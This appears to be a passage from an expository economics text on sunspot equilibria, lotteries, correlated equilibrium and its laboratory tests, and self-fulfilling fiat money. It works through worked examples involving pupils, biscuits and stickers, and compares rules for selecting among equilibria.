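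Ann and Ben could do much the same by taking turns. Ann bakes today and lends Ben eight biscuits, and Ben bakes tomorrow and repays her. Each eats eight biscuits a day and bakes every other day, so their average daily utility is 1.33, the same as the lottery's expected utility, and neither depends on luck. A fundamentals-only rule need not prevent this, because a person's savings and debts affect payoffs directly. When people can borrow and face the choice repeatedly, they can get much of the gain from the sunspot without it. Taking turns helps less when people make the choice only once or when nobody trusts a borrower.

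### If society can run a lottery instead

This argument applies to sunspots as well as lotteries. *Introduction to Sunspots and Lotteries* (Prescott and Shell, 2002) compares the two. In a sunspot market, people buy "a bicycle if the clock has stopped". In a lottery market, they buy "a bicycle with probability one half", and whoever runs the market must coordinate the draws so that winners never outnumber bicycles. Early lottery models, like Rogerson's, left out this step because they assumed a continuum of people.

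Sunspot markets and lottery markets usually lead to the same allocations. Garratt, Keister and colleagues (2002), in *Equilibrium Prices When the Sunspot Variable Is Continuous*, prove that they always do in exchange economies with perfect markets, if the sunspot can generate events of any probability. The main difficulty in the proof is that sunspot prices can differ between states in ways that lottery prices cannot. The paper shows that these differences do not change the equilibrium allocations, because prices proportional to the states' probabilities support every one of them.

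When both markets use the same random signal with a finite number of states, sunspot and lottery equilibrium allocations do not always match. Garratt, Keister and Shell (2004), in *Comparing Sunspot Equilibrium and Lottery Equilibrium Allocations*, show that every lottery equilibrium allocation is then also a sunspot equilibrium allocation, and that the reverse is true for almost all such signals.

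In one of their exceptions, three people own 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 of a single indivisible good. The wheel has one slot with probability 1/2 and two with probability 1/4 each. The good costs 0.4 in the first slot and 0.3 in each of the others. The person who owns 0.4 buys the first slot and gets the good half the time. The other two cannot afford that slot, so each pays 0.3 for a quarter chance. A lottery market could not sustain these prices, because a dealer could buy a half chance for 0.4, split it into two quarter chances and sell them for 0.3 each.

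With a continuous signal, the three people would get the good with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The coarse wheel therefore shifts a probability of 0.1 from the two poorer people combined to the richest. Restrictions on randomness typically redistribute in this way in these economies, but they cannot be a Pareto improvement because markets are otherwise perfect.

So if society runs a lottery that can offer any probability, it can ban sunspots in these economies without giving up any Pareto improvement. But the ban has to exempt the lottery. The winning number doesn't affect tastes, endowments or technology, so a rule that forbids outcomes to depend on irrelevant random events would forbid the draw too, and Ann and Ben would be back to half a bicycle each. Treating the lottery as part of policy, which counts as a fundamental, would avoid this. That seems reasonable, but it means accepting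 that irrelevant randomness can be useful.

Garratt, Keister and their co-authors point out that a lottery's operator may not be trustworthy, and cite Plato, who recommended a rigged lottery for the right to have children. A public event outside everyone's control is harder to rig. Illegal "numbers" games in New York avoided this problem by taking their winning numbers from racetrack figures, such as the total amount bet on a given day. A ban that allowed official lotteries but not trades on public signals would do the most harm where people have good reason to distrust officials.

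Random signals can also help when people have private information. In *Lotteries, Sunspots, and Incentive Constraints* (Kehoe, Levine and Prescott, 2002), people want insurance against a bad harvest but can hide a good one. An insurer has to make lying unattractive, and random payments can sometimes help. Lotteries and sunspots are again equivalent, provided the contracts forbid later trade. Otherwise someone with a good harvest could claim the insurance payment and exchange it for something they wanted more. The need for randomness is more limited here, because the equilibrium involves no lotteries if all goods are divisible and, as is commonly assumed, people mind a given risk less as they get richer.

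### Better before the draw, worse after it

Everyone in these examples gains in expected utility, but after the draw some people may wish it had never happened. How badly they do varies a good deal. In the table, the bicycle is worth 1 in each case.

| | Without a signal | Before the draw | Lucky person afterwards | Unlucky person afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle only | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
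| Bicycle and cake | 1 | 1.21 | 1.71 | 0.71 |
| Baking | 1 | 1.33 | 2.83 | −0.17 |

When there is only a bicycle, the loser ends up with what they would have had without the signal. The sunspot is therefore a Pareto improvement even after the result is known, and the loser gains nothing by going back on the deal. In the other two examples, the loser is worse off than without the signal. The unlucky baker could do better by breaking the agreement and keeping all 16 biscuits, so the gain depends on contracts being enforceable.

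The person with a job is the unlucky one because the example assumes that working does not change how much anyone enjoys a biscuit. Full insurance therefore gives everyone the same amount to eat, and the unemployed also get the day off. *Involuntary unemployment in economies with efficient risk sharing*, by Rogerson and Randall Wright, finds that the unemployed are worse off exactly when an increase in wealth would reduce unemployment. In the baking example, giving everyone extra biscuits would lower the best share of people to put to work, which fits with the unemployed being better off.

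Whether the later loss counts against the sunspot depends on whether we judge the sunspot before or after the draw. Ann and Ben both exist before the draw, know the odds and would both agree to it, so expected utility is a natural standard. This makes their case easier to judge than the case of the pupils who enrolled after the clock had stopped.

### Fluctuations under increasing returns

Technology can create a similar reason to prefer extremes to averages. If doubling everyone's hours more than doubles output, people can produce more by working hard at some times and resting at others than by working steadily. Christiano and Harrison (1998), in *Chaos, Sunspots and Automatic Stabilizers*, study a model in which each firm is more productive when other firms produce more. In the economy as a whole, output is

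$$y = k\,n^2,$$

where $k$ is capital and $n$ is the fraction of their time that people work. If people expect others to work a lot, they expect work to pay well, so they work a lot too and prove one another right. The model therefore has many equilibria, including some in which employment varies with sunspots.

These fluctuations affect welfare in two opposing ways. They raise average output for the same average hours, which Christiano and Harrison call the bunching effect. With capital fixed, alternating between $n=0.2$ and $n=0.4$ gives an average $n^2$ of 0.10, compared with 0.09 at a constant 0.3, so output is 11 per cent higher. The fluctuations also reduce welfare through the concavity effect, because people dislike swings in their consumption and leisure.

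To see which effect is larger, the authors simulated 1,000 histories for each sunspot equilibrium, all starting from the same level of employment, and compared average lifetime utility with that of an equilibrium with constant employment of about 0.31. In two of the sunspot equilibria, employment fluctuates around that level, slightly in one and widely in the other. In the third, it occasionally jumps very high, then collapses and recovers slowly. They expressed the differences in utility as permanent changes in consumption.

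| Equilibrium | Lifetime utility | Reported change in consumption | Change implied by the utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant employment | −378.49 | | |
| Mild sunspots | −378.21 | +0.9% | +0.2% |
| Strong sunspots | −363.35 | +11.2% | +11.8% |
| Leaps and collapses | −570.58 | −289% | −76% |

The last column applies the paper's formula to the published utilities. The results differ from the paper's reported figures, one of which cannot be right as it stands, since nobody can lose 289 per cent of their consumption. Both columns show gains and losses in the same cases. The gain from mild sunspots is too close to the simulation error to mean much, but the gain from strong sunspots is about seven times the error. The bunching effect outweighs the concavity effect with strong sunspots, but the concavity effect is much the larger when employment rises and falls sharply.

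Removing the fluctuations can therefore make people worse off. Christiano and Harrison describe a tax that removes them by being positive when employment is above 0.31 and negative when it is below. With this tax in place, employment is constant in the only equilibrium where people always work some but not all of the time. Employment stays at 0.31, so nobody ever pays the tax. The tax makes people better off if employment would otherwise have leapt and collapsed, but worse off if it would otherwise have followed strong sunspots.

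But this does not make sunspots the best available policy. All four equilibria are inefficient, because firms ignore the benefit that their production brings to others. A subsidy that makes people take account of the benefit, and that shrinks if employment rises too far, gives an efficient equilibrium with no fluctuations. A government that could use it would have no need of sunspots. (The efficient plan has people working 98 per cent of the time while capital nearly doubles every quarter, so the model is better for showing what is possible than for setting policy.)

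The result that the efficient path is constant also depends on the assumption that output is proportional to capital. In *Increasing Returns and Optimal Oscillating Labor Supply* (Dupor and Lehnert, 2002), capital has diminishing returns, and the best plan can alternate bursts of work with rest. A burst of work builds up capital, which makes the next hour of work more productive and so increases the output lost by taking a holiday. If output is proportional to capital, the holiday never becomes worth taking. With diminishing returns, the lost output rises more slowly than the capital stock, and beyond some point people do best to stop work and live off what they have built up. A policy that removed all fluctuations would then rule out the best outcome.

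A fundamentals-only rule would not necessarily exclude the socially better outcome. In Dupor and Lehnert's discrete-time model, the optimal amount of work depends on the level of capital, which is a fundamental, so the rule would allow the resulting cycles even though a policy of keeping output steady would not. The rule would exclude the best plan only where that plan includes gambles over how much capital to carry forward, which happens for some starting levels of capital. Even then, a carefully chosen plan without gambles can sometimes come arbitrarily close.

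## Public and private signals that coordinate players

Ann and Ben have used the clock to write contracts and trade biscuits, but a random signal can also help people who trade nothing and only need to guess what someone else will do. In the earliest sunspot models, the random event was part of the description of the economy. Goenka and Shell (1997), in *Robustness of sunspot equilibria*, explain that some later models make it part of the solution instead, as game theorists do. A game with no randomness in its rules can still have a random outcome if the players watch something random and act on it.

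### A coin that both players can see

Suppose Ann and Ben want to spend break together but cannot talk beforehand. Ann prefers football and Ben prefers chess. If both choose football, Ann gets a payoff of 2 and Ben gets 1. If both choose chess, the payoffs are reversed, and if they choose different activities, both get 0.

"Always football" and "always chess" are both equilibria, and each favours one child. Without a signal, the only equilibrium that treats them alike has each child go to their own favourite with probability 2/3. Ben is then indifferent, because football gives him an average of $\tfrac23\times1$ and chess gives him $\tfrac13\times2$, and the same is true for Ann. They meet with probability only 4/9, and each gets 2/3 on average.

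Now suppose the hall clock is equally likely to be running or stopped, and they go to football if it is running and to chess if it has stopped. They always meet, and each gets 1.5 on average. Nobody has to enforce this, because when the clock is running, Ben gets 1 from football and nothing from sitting alone at a chessboard.

The clock is a Pareto improvement on the equilibrium that gives each of them 2/3, but not on "always football", where Ann gets 2. All three ways of always meeting give the children a combined payoff of 3. A ban on sunspots therefore doesn't lower their total if they can settle on one game for good, but it does stop them from sharing the advantage. Taking turns would also share it, but the ban on payoff-irrelevant history rules that out, because yesterday's game matters today only because both children expect it to. When Ann and Ben took turns at baking, by contrast,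 one of them owed the other biscuits, and the debt affected payoffs.

Traffic lights work in the same way. Suppose two drivers meet at a crossroads, and each gets 2 for going first, 1 for waiting while the other goes, 0 if both wait and −10 if they crash. Without a light, the symmetric equilibrium has each driver go with probability 2/13, and each gets only about 0.15 on average, mostly because both usually wait. A light that is equally likely to favour either road gives each driver 1.5 on average. Both would obey it even without police. A driver with a green light expects the other to stop, so going gives 2 and waiting gives 0. A driver with a red light expects the other to go, so waiting gives 1 and going gives −10.

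The colours have no effect on payoffs except through what drivers expect of each other, so the light is a sunspot. The convention of giving way to the right needs no equipment, but it also depends on an irrelevant fact, the side each car came from. A rule that excluded every such signal would leave the drivers with the 0.15, or with one road that always has priority.

In a correlated equilibrium, each player follows a signal or recommendation because doing so is best if the others follow theirs. A Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is best given the others' strategies, is the special case where the players' choices are statistically independent.

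### Recommendations given in private

Robert Aumann, who introduced correlated equilibrium in 1974, showed that players can sometimes do better still if each sees only part of the signal. In the standard example, the game of chicken, Ann and Ben are cycling towards each other on a narrow path, and each can keep going or give way. Ann's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Ben gives way | Ben keeps going |
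|---|---|---|
| Ann gives way | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Ann keeps going | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

In the symmetric equilibrium without a signal, each player gives way with probability 2/3 and has an expected payoff of about 4.67. Tossing a coin to decide who gives way would reduce this to 4.5. No public signal can give both players more than 4.67, because their play after seeing it must be an equilibrium of the game itself, and no equilibrium of this game gives them a combined payoff above 9.33.

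Now suppose a teacher puts four cards in a hat. Two say "both give way", one says "Ann keeps going, Ben gives way", and one says the reverse. The teacher draws a card and privately tells each child only what that child should do. If both obey, each gets

$$\frac{6+6+7+2}{4}=5.25.$$

The children have reason to obey. If the teacher tells Ann to keep going, she knows that Ben will give way, so she gets 7 by obeying and 6 by disobeying. If the teacher tells her to give way, three cards are possible, and Ben also gives way on two of them. Obeying gives her $\tfrac23\times6+\tfrac13\times2\approx4.67$, and keeping going gives her $\tfrac23\times7\approx4.67$. She is indifferent, which is why 5.25 is the limit. With a third "both give way" card in the hat, she would get 5 by obeying and 5.25 by disobeying, so the scheme would fail. With only one such card, each child would get 5 on average, but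 a child told to give way would strictly prefer to obey, getting 4 rather than 3.5.

The general condition comes from the same comparison. Let $p$ be the probability that the teacher tells both to give way, and $q$ the probability of each of the other two cards, so that $p+2q=1$. A child who hears "give way" obeys if

$$6p+2q\ge 7p,$$

which means that $p$ can be at most one half. Each child's average payoff is $4.5+1.5p$, so it is highest at that limit. Telling both children to keep going some of the time would only lower it.

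The instructions must stay secret because if Ann overheard the teacher telling Ben to give way, she would keep going even if she had been told to give way. She follows an instruction to give way only because Ben might keep going.

This example is a stronger objection to a fundamentals-only rule than the first one. The recommendations raise the children's total payoff to 10.5, which is more than they can get from any equilibrium without a signal or any public lottery over such equilibria. The school could also improve the outcome by changing the payoffs. If it imposed a fine of slightly more than 1 on anyone who kept going, both children would always give way, each would get 6, and nobody would ever pay the fine. A fundamentals-only rule allows this, because policy is a fundamental. But the school would have to see who kept going and be able to collect the fine, so a teacher who can only give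 advice still needs the hat.

Aumann later argued that correlated equilibrium does not require anyone to instruct the players. *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2010) describes his 1987 proof that if players are rational and start from the same beliefs about everything they might observe, their choices must follow the pattern of some correlated equilibrium. On that view, a theorist who keeps only Nash equilibria discards outcomes that are consistent with rationality. Faruk Gul objected that the shared starting beliefs are a strong assumption whose origin needs explaining. One answer is a mediator, either a person or a machine, that publicly announces the odds.

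### Whether people follow signals in the laboratory

Duffy and Fisher (2005), in *Sunspots in the Laboratory*, reported the first direct evidence of sunspot equilibria, in which irrelevant random announcements moved markets. The trading rules made a large difference. Sunspot equilibria always occurred in a call market, where traders submitted bids and offers without seeing anyone else's, but only occasionally in a double auction, where traders could watch bids and offers come in. Presumably people have less use for an irrelevant announcement when they can see what others are doing.

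The traders also needed a common understanding of what the announcement meant. In theory, they should not need one, because meaningless messages should work as well as messages that name the actions. Duffy, Lai and Lim (2016) tested this in an experiment in *Coordination via correlation*, using a game like the choice between football and chess.

Duffy and Feltovich tested private recommendations in a game of chicken with slightly different payoffs. Both players got 7 if both gave way and nothing if neither did. If only one gave way, that player got 3 and the other got 9. Without a signal, the symmetric equilibrium gives each player 5.4 on average. The 192 subjects, mostly Pittsburgh undergraduates, each played 40 rounds against changing opponents, 20 of them with recommendations. They knew the probabilities used to generate the recommendations but saw only their own before choosing. A quiz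 made sure they understood that they could ignore the recommendations.

Each quarter of the subjects received a different kind of recommendation. The "good" kind resembled the teacher's hat, with one card of each type. The "coin" kind always told exactly one player to give way. The "bad" kind never told both to give way, and a fifth of the time it told both to keep going. All three are correlated equilibria. The "too good" kind told both to give way 80 per cent of the time. It is not an equilibrium, because a player told to give way does better to keep going if the other obeys.

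| Recommendations | Payoff if all obey | Followed | Expected to match by chance | Actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 6.33 | 73% | 53% | 5.44 |
| Coin | 6.00 | 67% | 50% | 5.65 |
| Bad | 4.80 | 54% | 48% | 5.18 |
| Too good | 6.80 | 60% | 58% | 5.35 |
| None | | | | 5.39 |

The fourth column shows how often players would have matched their recommendations by ignoring them and playing the symmetric equilibrium. Players clearly used the good and coin recommendations. Politeness to the experimenters did not make them follow the too-good ones, and by the last five rounds they followed only about half of those.

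Good recommendations should have raised the average payoff by nearly 1 point, but they raised it by only about 0.06. Players ignored a quarter of recommendations, and both kept going 14 per cent of the time, although the good recommendations never called for it. The differences in payoff between the four kinds are not statistically significant. Duffy and Feltovich also describe an earlier experiment by Cason and Sharma in which the potential gain was much larger, with 31.1 points for obedience against 20.4 in the symmetric equilibrium. Subjects followed about 80 per cent of recommendations and earned well above 20.4. A private signal can therefore raise payoffs, but the gain shrinks quickly when people disobey.

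In the rounds without recommendations, paired players' choices were close to independent. This is evidence against the idea that correlated equilibria arise without a device, at least among strangers who keep changing partners and cannot talk.

Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer (2017), in *The Power of Sunspots*, studied signals that nobody recommended following. Students in Berlin played in pairs. Each chose a whole number from 0 to 100, and both earned 200 points minus one fiftieth of the squared difference between their numbers. Choosing the same number is always an equilibrium and earns both players 200 points, whatever the number. The safest choice is 50, because it is never more than 50 away from the other player's. Depending on the treatment, students saw a random signal of 0 or 100, which they knew had no effect on payoffs. They played 80 rounds in groups of six, with new pairs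 each round.

| Signal | Where the groups settled | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | All 6 at 50 | 199.2 |
| Public | All 6 on the signal | 195.4 |
| Private, the same for both players 62.5% of the time | All 6 at 50 | 196.7 |
| Private, the same 90.5% of the time | 3 at 50, 2 near 10 or 90, 1 nowhere | 188.6 |
| Public and private together | 5 on the public signal, 2 at 25 or 75, 1 at 50, 4 nowhere | 189.6 |

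The public signal led every group to move from the safe number to one of the extremes, without any training. In the last 20 rounds they lost almost nothing by doing so, earning 199.6.

Private signals did more damage. They cannot sustain an equilibrium in this game as they can in chicken, because the players only want to match. Suppose Ben chooses whatever number his signal shows, and the two signals agree 90.5 per cent of the time. When Ann sees 0, Ben's average choice is 9.5, so she does best to choose about 10. But if Ann chooses 10 or 90, Ben does best to choose about 18 when he sees 0, and further rounds of this reasoning lead both of them to 50. Two groups stopped near the first step. Fehr and colleagues point out that these groups had little reason to go on, because the best reply to someone who follows the signal earns 183 points and following it too earns 181. With less closely correlated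 signals, the figures are 153 and 125, and all the groups learned to ignore the signals.

Adding private signals to a public one also made coordination worse. Paired players chose the same number, or numbers one apart, 83 per cent of the time with the public signal alone and 55 per cent of the time with both. The students who lost money in these treatments did so because they failed to match their partners' choices. They could not have settled on a worse equilibrium, because there was none.

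### Trading against a bad signal

When some equilibria are worse for everyone, markets may limit how often a signal can select them. In Jovanovic and Tsyrennikov's model, markets do this by changing people's incentive to work.

A simplified version has equal numbers of poor people, who start with 1 unit of food, and rich people, who start with 3. Anyone can also work. Work yields 1 unit if everyone does it and nothing if nobody else does, so "everyone works" and "nobody works" are both equilibria, and everyone prefers the first. Utility is logarithmic, and people find work worth the effort only if they have no more than 3.1 units from other sources. A sunspot determines which equilibrium occurs. Without assets, the probability that nobody works can be anything from zero to one.

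Suppose people can trade claims that pay out in one sunspot state or the other. The poor have more to fear from idleness, so they buy insurance against it from the rich and in return promise them food if everyone works. With these numbers, the units of food promised to each rich person equal half the probability of idleness. If that probability is 10 per cent, the rich expect 0.05 units on top of their 3, and they still work. If it is 60 per cent, they expect 0.3 units and would have 3.3 without working, so they stay at home, and "everyone works" is no longer an equilibrium. The two outcomes can alternate only if the probability of idleness is 20 per cent or less.

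Trading shares and safe bonds has the same effect as trading on the sunspot itself, because people can tell from output which equilibrium has occurred. In Jovanovic and Tsyrennikov's numerical example, a disaster reduces consumption by 29 per cent and can have a probability of at most 2 per cent. That limit depends heavily on the parameters. In the simplified version, raising the threshold for working from 3.1 to 3.5 units removes it.

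Trade does not guarantee the better outcome either. The equilibrium in which nobody ever works remains, because there is nothing to insure when idleness is certain. If people had been working half the time, they could no longer do so once the market opened, and might end up working more often or never. The 2014 version of the paper emphasises the welfare gain, but the abstract of the 2022 version stresses that opening markets "may destroy the high equilibrium".

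### Whether people follow a signal that harms them

Without such markets, people protect themselves from a harmful signal mainly by ignoring it. Subjects in Duffy and Feltovich's experiment mostly ignored bad recommendations, following them only slightly more often than chance would predict. Following them was as much an equilibrium as following good ones, since a player who expected the other to follow did best to follow too. But once enough people ignored the recommendations, the rest had almost nothing to gain by following them. Duffy and Feltovich conclude that correlated equilibria are likely to matter in practice only if they improve on Nash equilibrium.

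That conclusion does not extend to every game. In a stag hunt, catching a stag requires cooperation and yields more, but hunting hare is safer because each hunter can catch one alone. Siebert and Yang (2017), in *Discoordination and Miscoordination Caused by Sunspots in the Laboratory*, had fixed groups of three play such a game repeatedly, with a random signal pointing to one choice or the other. At first the signal led to play that was not an equilibrium. In the long run it could lead groups to settle on the worse equilibrium, and some groups came to follow the signal when it pointed more often to the safe choice.

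In *Are Sunspots Learnable?*, Arifovic, Evans and Kostyshyna (2018) found a similar result in an experiment with a small model economy where firms make one another more productive, as in Christiano and Harrison's model. Subjects coordinated on random announcements that moved the economy between a high-profit state and a low-profit one, although all of them would have been better off staying in the high-profit state. Some groups ignored the announcements and settled in one state, sometimes the low-profit one.

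The result probably differs from chicken because ignoring a signal that others follow has different consequences in the two games. In Duffy and Feltovich's game, a few disobedient players made the bad recommendations useless to everyone else. In a stag hunt, it can take only a few players following a signal to hunt hares to spoil the hunt, so even someone who thinks the signal is nonsense has reason to hunt hares too. Fehr and colleagues cite an experiment that fits this explanation, in which one equilibrium was both the most profitable and the safest, and groups did not coordinate on the sunspot. They also cite a bank-run experiment in which sunspots affected behaviour only when people were very unsure what others would do.

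## Money as a self-fulfilling convention

A shopkeeper accepts a banknote only because they expect someone else to accept it later, and that person will accept it only for the same reason. Whether a fundamentals-only rule excludes this kind of money depends on the version of the rule, and how much we lose by excluding it depends on what people could do instead.

### What people lose when money is worthless

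Suppose each pupil spends two years at the school and gets three biscuits in the first year and one in the second. Biscuits go stale, so nobody can keep them for the following year. A pupil's lifetime utility is the natural logarithm of what they eat in the first year plus the natural logarithm of what they eat in the second. This is an overlapping-generations model. Paul Samuelson used one in 1958 to explain how useless paper could have value, and Wallace (1978), in *The Overlapping-Generations Model of Fiat Money*, built on it. (Fiat money is money that is useless in itself and that nobody promises to exchange for anything else.)

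First-years would like to lend a biscuit now and get one back next year, but they cannot find a borrower. The second-years will have left by then, the other first-years want to lend too, and the pupils who will have biscuits to spare next year have not arrived yet. So everyone eats three biscuits in their first year and one in their second, which gives a utility of $\ln 3 + \ln 1 \approx 1.10$.

Now suppose that each second-year owns 100 stickers and that the number of stickers never changes. If everyone expects 100 stickers to buy a biscuit next year, each first-year gives up a biscuit for 100 stickers and spends them a year later. Every pupil then eats two biscuits each year and has a utility of $2\ln 2 \approx 1.39$. The gain is worth as much to them as 15 per cent more biscuits in both years. The second-years who own the stickers at the start also gain, since they eat two biscuits instead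 of one and give up nothing they wanted.

This is a Pareto improvement without any randomness, so nobody regrets it afterwards, whereas the losers of a job lottery might. But there is also an equilibrium in which stickers are worthless, as in the playground. No pupil can change this alone, because a first-year who accepted stickers would lose a biscuit and gain nothing.

The gain also depends on when pupils get their biscuits. If they got one in the first year and three in the second, they would want to borrow, which they cannot do by buying stickers. Hornstein and Krusell show in their textbook chapter *Money* that money cannot have value in this case and that the outcome without it is already Pareto efficient. Every new pupil would still prefer two biscuits in each year, but the pupils already in their second year at the start would have to give one up.

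### How money can lose its value

Stickers can also have some value now and gradually lose it. Let $m_t$ be the number of biscuits that 100 stickers buy in year $t$. A first-year who buys 100 stickers eats $3-m_t$ biscuits this year and $1+m_{t+1}$ next year. Spending slightly more on stickers costs $1/(3-m_t)$ in utility per biscuit given up. It brings $m_{t+1}/m_t$ biscuits next year, each worth $1/(1+m_{t+1})$. A pupil who is content with 100 stickers must find these equal:

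$$\frac{1}{3-m_t}=\frac{m_{t+1}}{m_t}\cdot\frac{1}{1+m_{t+1}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m_{t+1}=\frac{m_t}{3-2m_t}.$$

If $m$ starts at 0 or 1, it stays there. The table shows what happens if it starts at 0.9.

| Year | Biscuits that 100 stickers buy | Stickers needed for one biscuit | Lifetime utility of that year's new pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 111 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 133 | 1.22 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 200 | 1.14 |
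| 4 | 0.25 | 400 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 1,000 | 1.10 |

The price of a biscuit rises by 20 per cent in the first year, then by 50 per cent, and eventually almost triples every year, although nobody has printed any new stickers. As in the Cagan example, nobody makes a wrong forecast. Each year's pupils give up fewer biscuits for stickers because they expect a larger loss.

Every starting value between 0 and 1 gives a path like this one. A starting value above 1 does not give an equilibrium. If 100 stickers bought 1.1 biscuits, they would have to buy 1.375 the next year and 5.5 the year after, but a first-year has only three biscuits to sell.

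Hornstein and Krusell point out that in these equilibria, the more biscuits the stickers buy at the start, the better off every generation is. The best equilibrium is the one in which 100 stickers always buy a biscuit, and the worst is the one in which stickers never have any value. Even a path on which stickers gradually become worthless is better for everyone than the worst equilibrium.

### How each rule classifies money

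Money pays nothing and has value only if people expect it to. The no-bubble version of the fundamentals-only rule therefore excludes valued money, but other versions allow it, and one of them selects the equilibrium in which money has value.

| Rule | Money keeps its value | Money gradually loses its value | Money is always worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bubbles | Excluded | Excluded | Allowed |
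| No extraneous variables (MSV) | Allowed | Excluded | Also free of bubbles, by McCallum's definition |
| Only locally unique equilibria | Allowed | Excluded | Excluded |
| No payoff-irrelevant history | Depends on whether holding money counts as payoff-relevant | Excluded | Allowed |

The no-bubble rule keeps only the worst equilibrium, because a sticker has no payoffs.

McCallum (1982), in *The Role of Overlapping-Generations Models in Monetary Economics*, reaches a different result with the MSV criterion. He looks for a price level that depends only on the money stock, and finds one proportional to it. In the school, a biscuit costs 100 stickers if each second-year has 100, and 200 if each has 200. He sets aside the paths on which money gradually loses its value, for the same reason that rules out runaway inflation in the Cagan example. But he says a path on which money is worthless in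 every period is also bubble-free.

The word "bubble" can mean opposite things. Hirano and Toda (2024), in *On Equilibrium Determinacy in Overlapping Generations Models with Money*, call the steady state with valued money "bubbly" and the one with worthless money "fundamental". McCallum's test instead concerns the variables people use to forecast prices, and does not require an asset to have payoffs.

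McCallum's criterion alone does not determine whether money is valued or worthless. The equation for the stickers is nonlinear, and both $m=1$ and $m=0$ satisfy it without any extraneous variable. McCallum gets valued money because he looks for a solution with a finite price level. To make the criterion select the better equilibrium, an economist would have to add that requirement, which already assumes that people accept money.

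Requiring determinacy does select between them. If 100 stickers buy 0.99 biscuits instead of 1, they buy 0.97 the next year, then 0.92, then 0.79. Small differences from $m=1$ roughly triple each year at first, so no other equilibrium path stays close to it. Near zero, differences shrink to about a third of their size each year, so a path that starts at 0.01 stays close to the worthless equilibrium forever, as do infinitely many others. Every path on which stickers lose their value also has other paths that stay close to it. Keeping only locally unique equilibria therefore leaves only the best one.

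Hirano and Toda find that this is common but not universal. In economies like the school, the worthless steady state is indeterminate whenever a steady state with valued money exists and people have some income when old. The steady state with valued money is determinate as long as old people are not too averse to risk. If people have no income when old, the worthless steady state can also be determinate, in which case the rule does not exclude it. If the economy also uses capital to produce goods, the worthless steady state can be either determinate or indeterminate, whatever people's preferences. In the model with 62-period lives that Farmer described, the rule would discard the steady state with valued money, so determinacy does not reliably identify the better equilibrium.

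Maskin and Tirole's restriction to payoff-relevant history is harder to apply. If everyone else ignored stickers, a pupil with 100 of them would face the same choices as a pupil with none, except that the first could give away some useless paper. If we disregard that difference, the two pupils' histories belong in the same group, so nobody may treat them differently and pupils cannot buy anything with stickers. If we count it, because it affects what a pupil can do, people may accept stickers at a constant price. Either way, the restriction rules out the paths on which stickers lose value, since the price changes each year while the pupils, the biscuits and the stickers stay the same.

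### Whether the example leaves out what money is for

McCallum does not think this model should guide monetary policy. People use money mainly to buy things, and he argues that an economy with a medium of exchange can have more goods or leisure than a barter economy. In the school, stickers change who eats the biscuits, but a first-year and a second-year eat four a year between them whether or not stickers have value. By his test, stickers are therefore a store of value and not a medium of exchange.

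This omission affects the model's predictions. Suppose pupils could keep biscuits in a tin, where a tenth crumbled every year, and the school increased the number of stickers by 20 per cent a year. Stickers would lose value faster than biscuits, so pupils would save biscuits and stickers would be worthless. Using plausible figures for depreciation and growth, McCallum calculates that money should become worthless if its supply grows by more than about 10 per cent a year. He expects many readers to find this hard to reconcile with experience, although the prediction applies only if people are sure that the money supply will keep growing at that rate forever.

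In the version McCallum prefers, holding money saves people time when they shop, so they hold some even when other assets keep their value better. Wallace and his colleague John Kareken objected that assumptions of this kind hide the reason money is useful. McCallum grants that their criticism has considerable merit, but replies that nobody can explain which objects serve as a medium of exchange by assuming that none do.

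Even if McCallum is right about the model, his objection does not support a ban on valued money. If money also makes trade easier, people lose more when it is worthless than the school example suggests.

Search models, such as Nobuhiro Kiyotaki and Randall Wright's (1989), try to explain why money helps people to trade. Suppose pupils make different kinds of sweets and meet in random pairs, and each has a one in ten chance of wanting what the other makes. Both want the other's sweets in only one meeting in a hundred, so barter is rare. In another 18, only one pupil wants the other's sweets, and they can trade if that pupil has a sticker and the other accepts it. Pupils who make sweets to order will therefore make more of them when stickers have value, which meets McCallum's test. But the value of stickers is still self-fulfilling. Obstfeld and Rogoff (2021), in *Revisiting speculative hyperinflations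 in monetary models*, note that money in Kiyotaki and Wright's model becomes worthless if everyone stops believing that others will accept it.

The difficulty of barter alone does not make money necessary. Jiang, Norman and colleagues (2024) explain in *Is Money Essential?* that if people could commit in advance, they would all agree to produce whenever someone asked. Even without commitment, they might still do so if everyone could see who had refused in the past and would refuse that person in turn. Economists call money essential if it allows better outcomes than people could otherwise sustain. The usual view is that money is essential only if people also have limited knowledge of one another's past conduct.

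The economist Narayana Kocherlakota concluded that money is a substitute for memory. In the school, a public list could replace the stickers. Each first-year would give a biscuit to a second-year who, according to the list, had given one the year before. Obeying would give a pupil a utility of 1.39 and refusing would give 1.10, so everyone would obey. A sticker provides the same evidence as an entry on the list, because a pupil who has stickers must have given up a biscuit to get them.

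The list has no bubble, so a society that followed the no-bubble rule could still use it to reach the outcome the rule excluded. But a restriction to payoff-relevant history would exclude the list, since whether a second-year gave a biscuit last year has no effect on anyone's appetite today. Experiments suggest that, in practice, people often find money easier to sustain than arrangements like the list.

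### Backing money with goods or taxes

A government can also change the fundamentals so that the good outcome is the only equilibrium. Obstfeld and Rogoff argue that it could do so by promising to redeem money for a small amount of goods.

Suppose the school promises to give a fifth of a biscuit for 100 stickers in every future year. Stickers can then never be worth less than that, because anyone could buy them for less and hand them in. They cannot be worth exactly that either, because their price could not fall any further, so each first-year would want to buy at least a whole biscuit's worth. But there are only 100 stickers per first-year, worth a fifth of a biscuit in total, so the price would have to rise.

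This small promise is enough to remove every path on which stickers lose their value. Solving the earlier equation for this year's value gives

$$m_t=\frac{3m_{t+1}}{1+2m_{t+1}}.$$

If 100 stickers will buy at least 0.2 biscuits next year, they must buy at least 0.43 this year. That is true every year, so they must also buy at least 0.43 next year, and therefore at least 0.69 this year. Repeating the argument gives 0.87, then 0.95, and so on up to 1. The only equilibrium left is the one in which 100 stickers always buy a biscuit and nobody asks the school to keep its promise. In earlier work, Obstfeld and Rogoff showed that even a small chance of a small redemption is enough to rule out the other equilibria.

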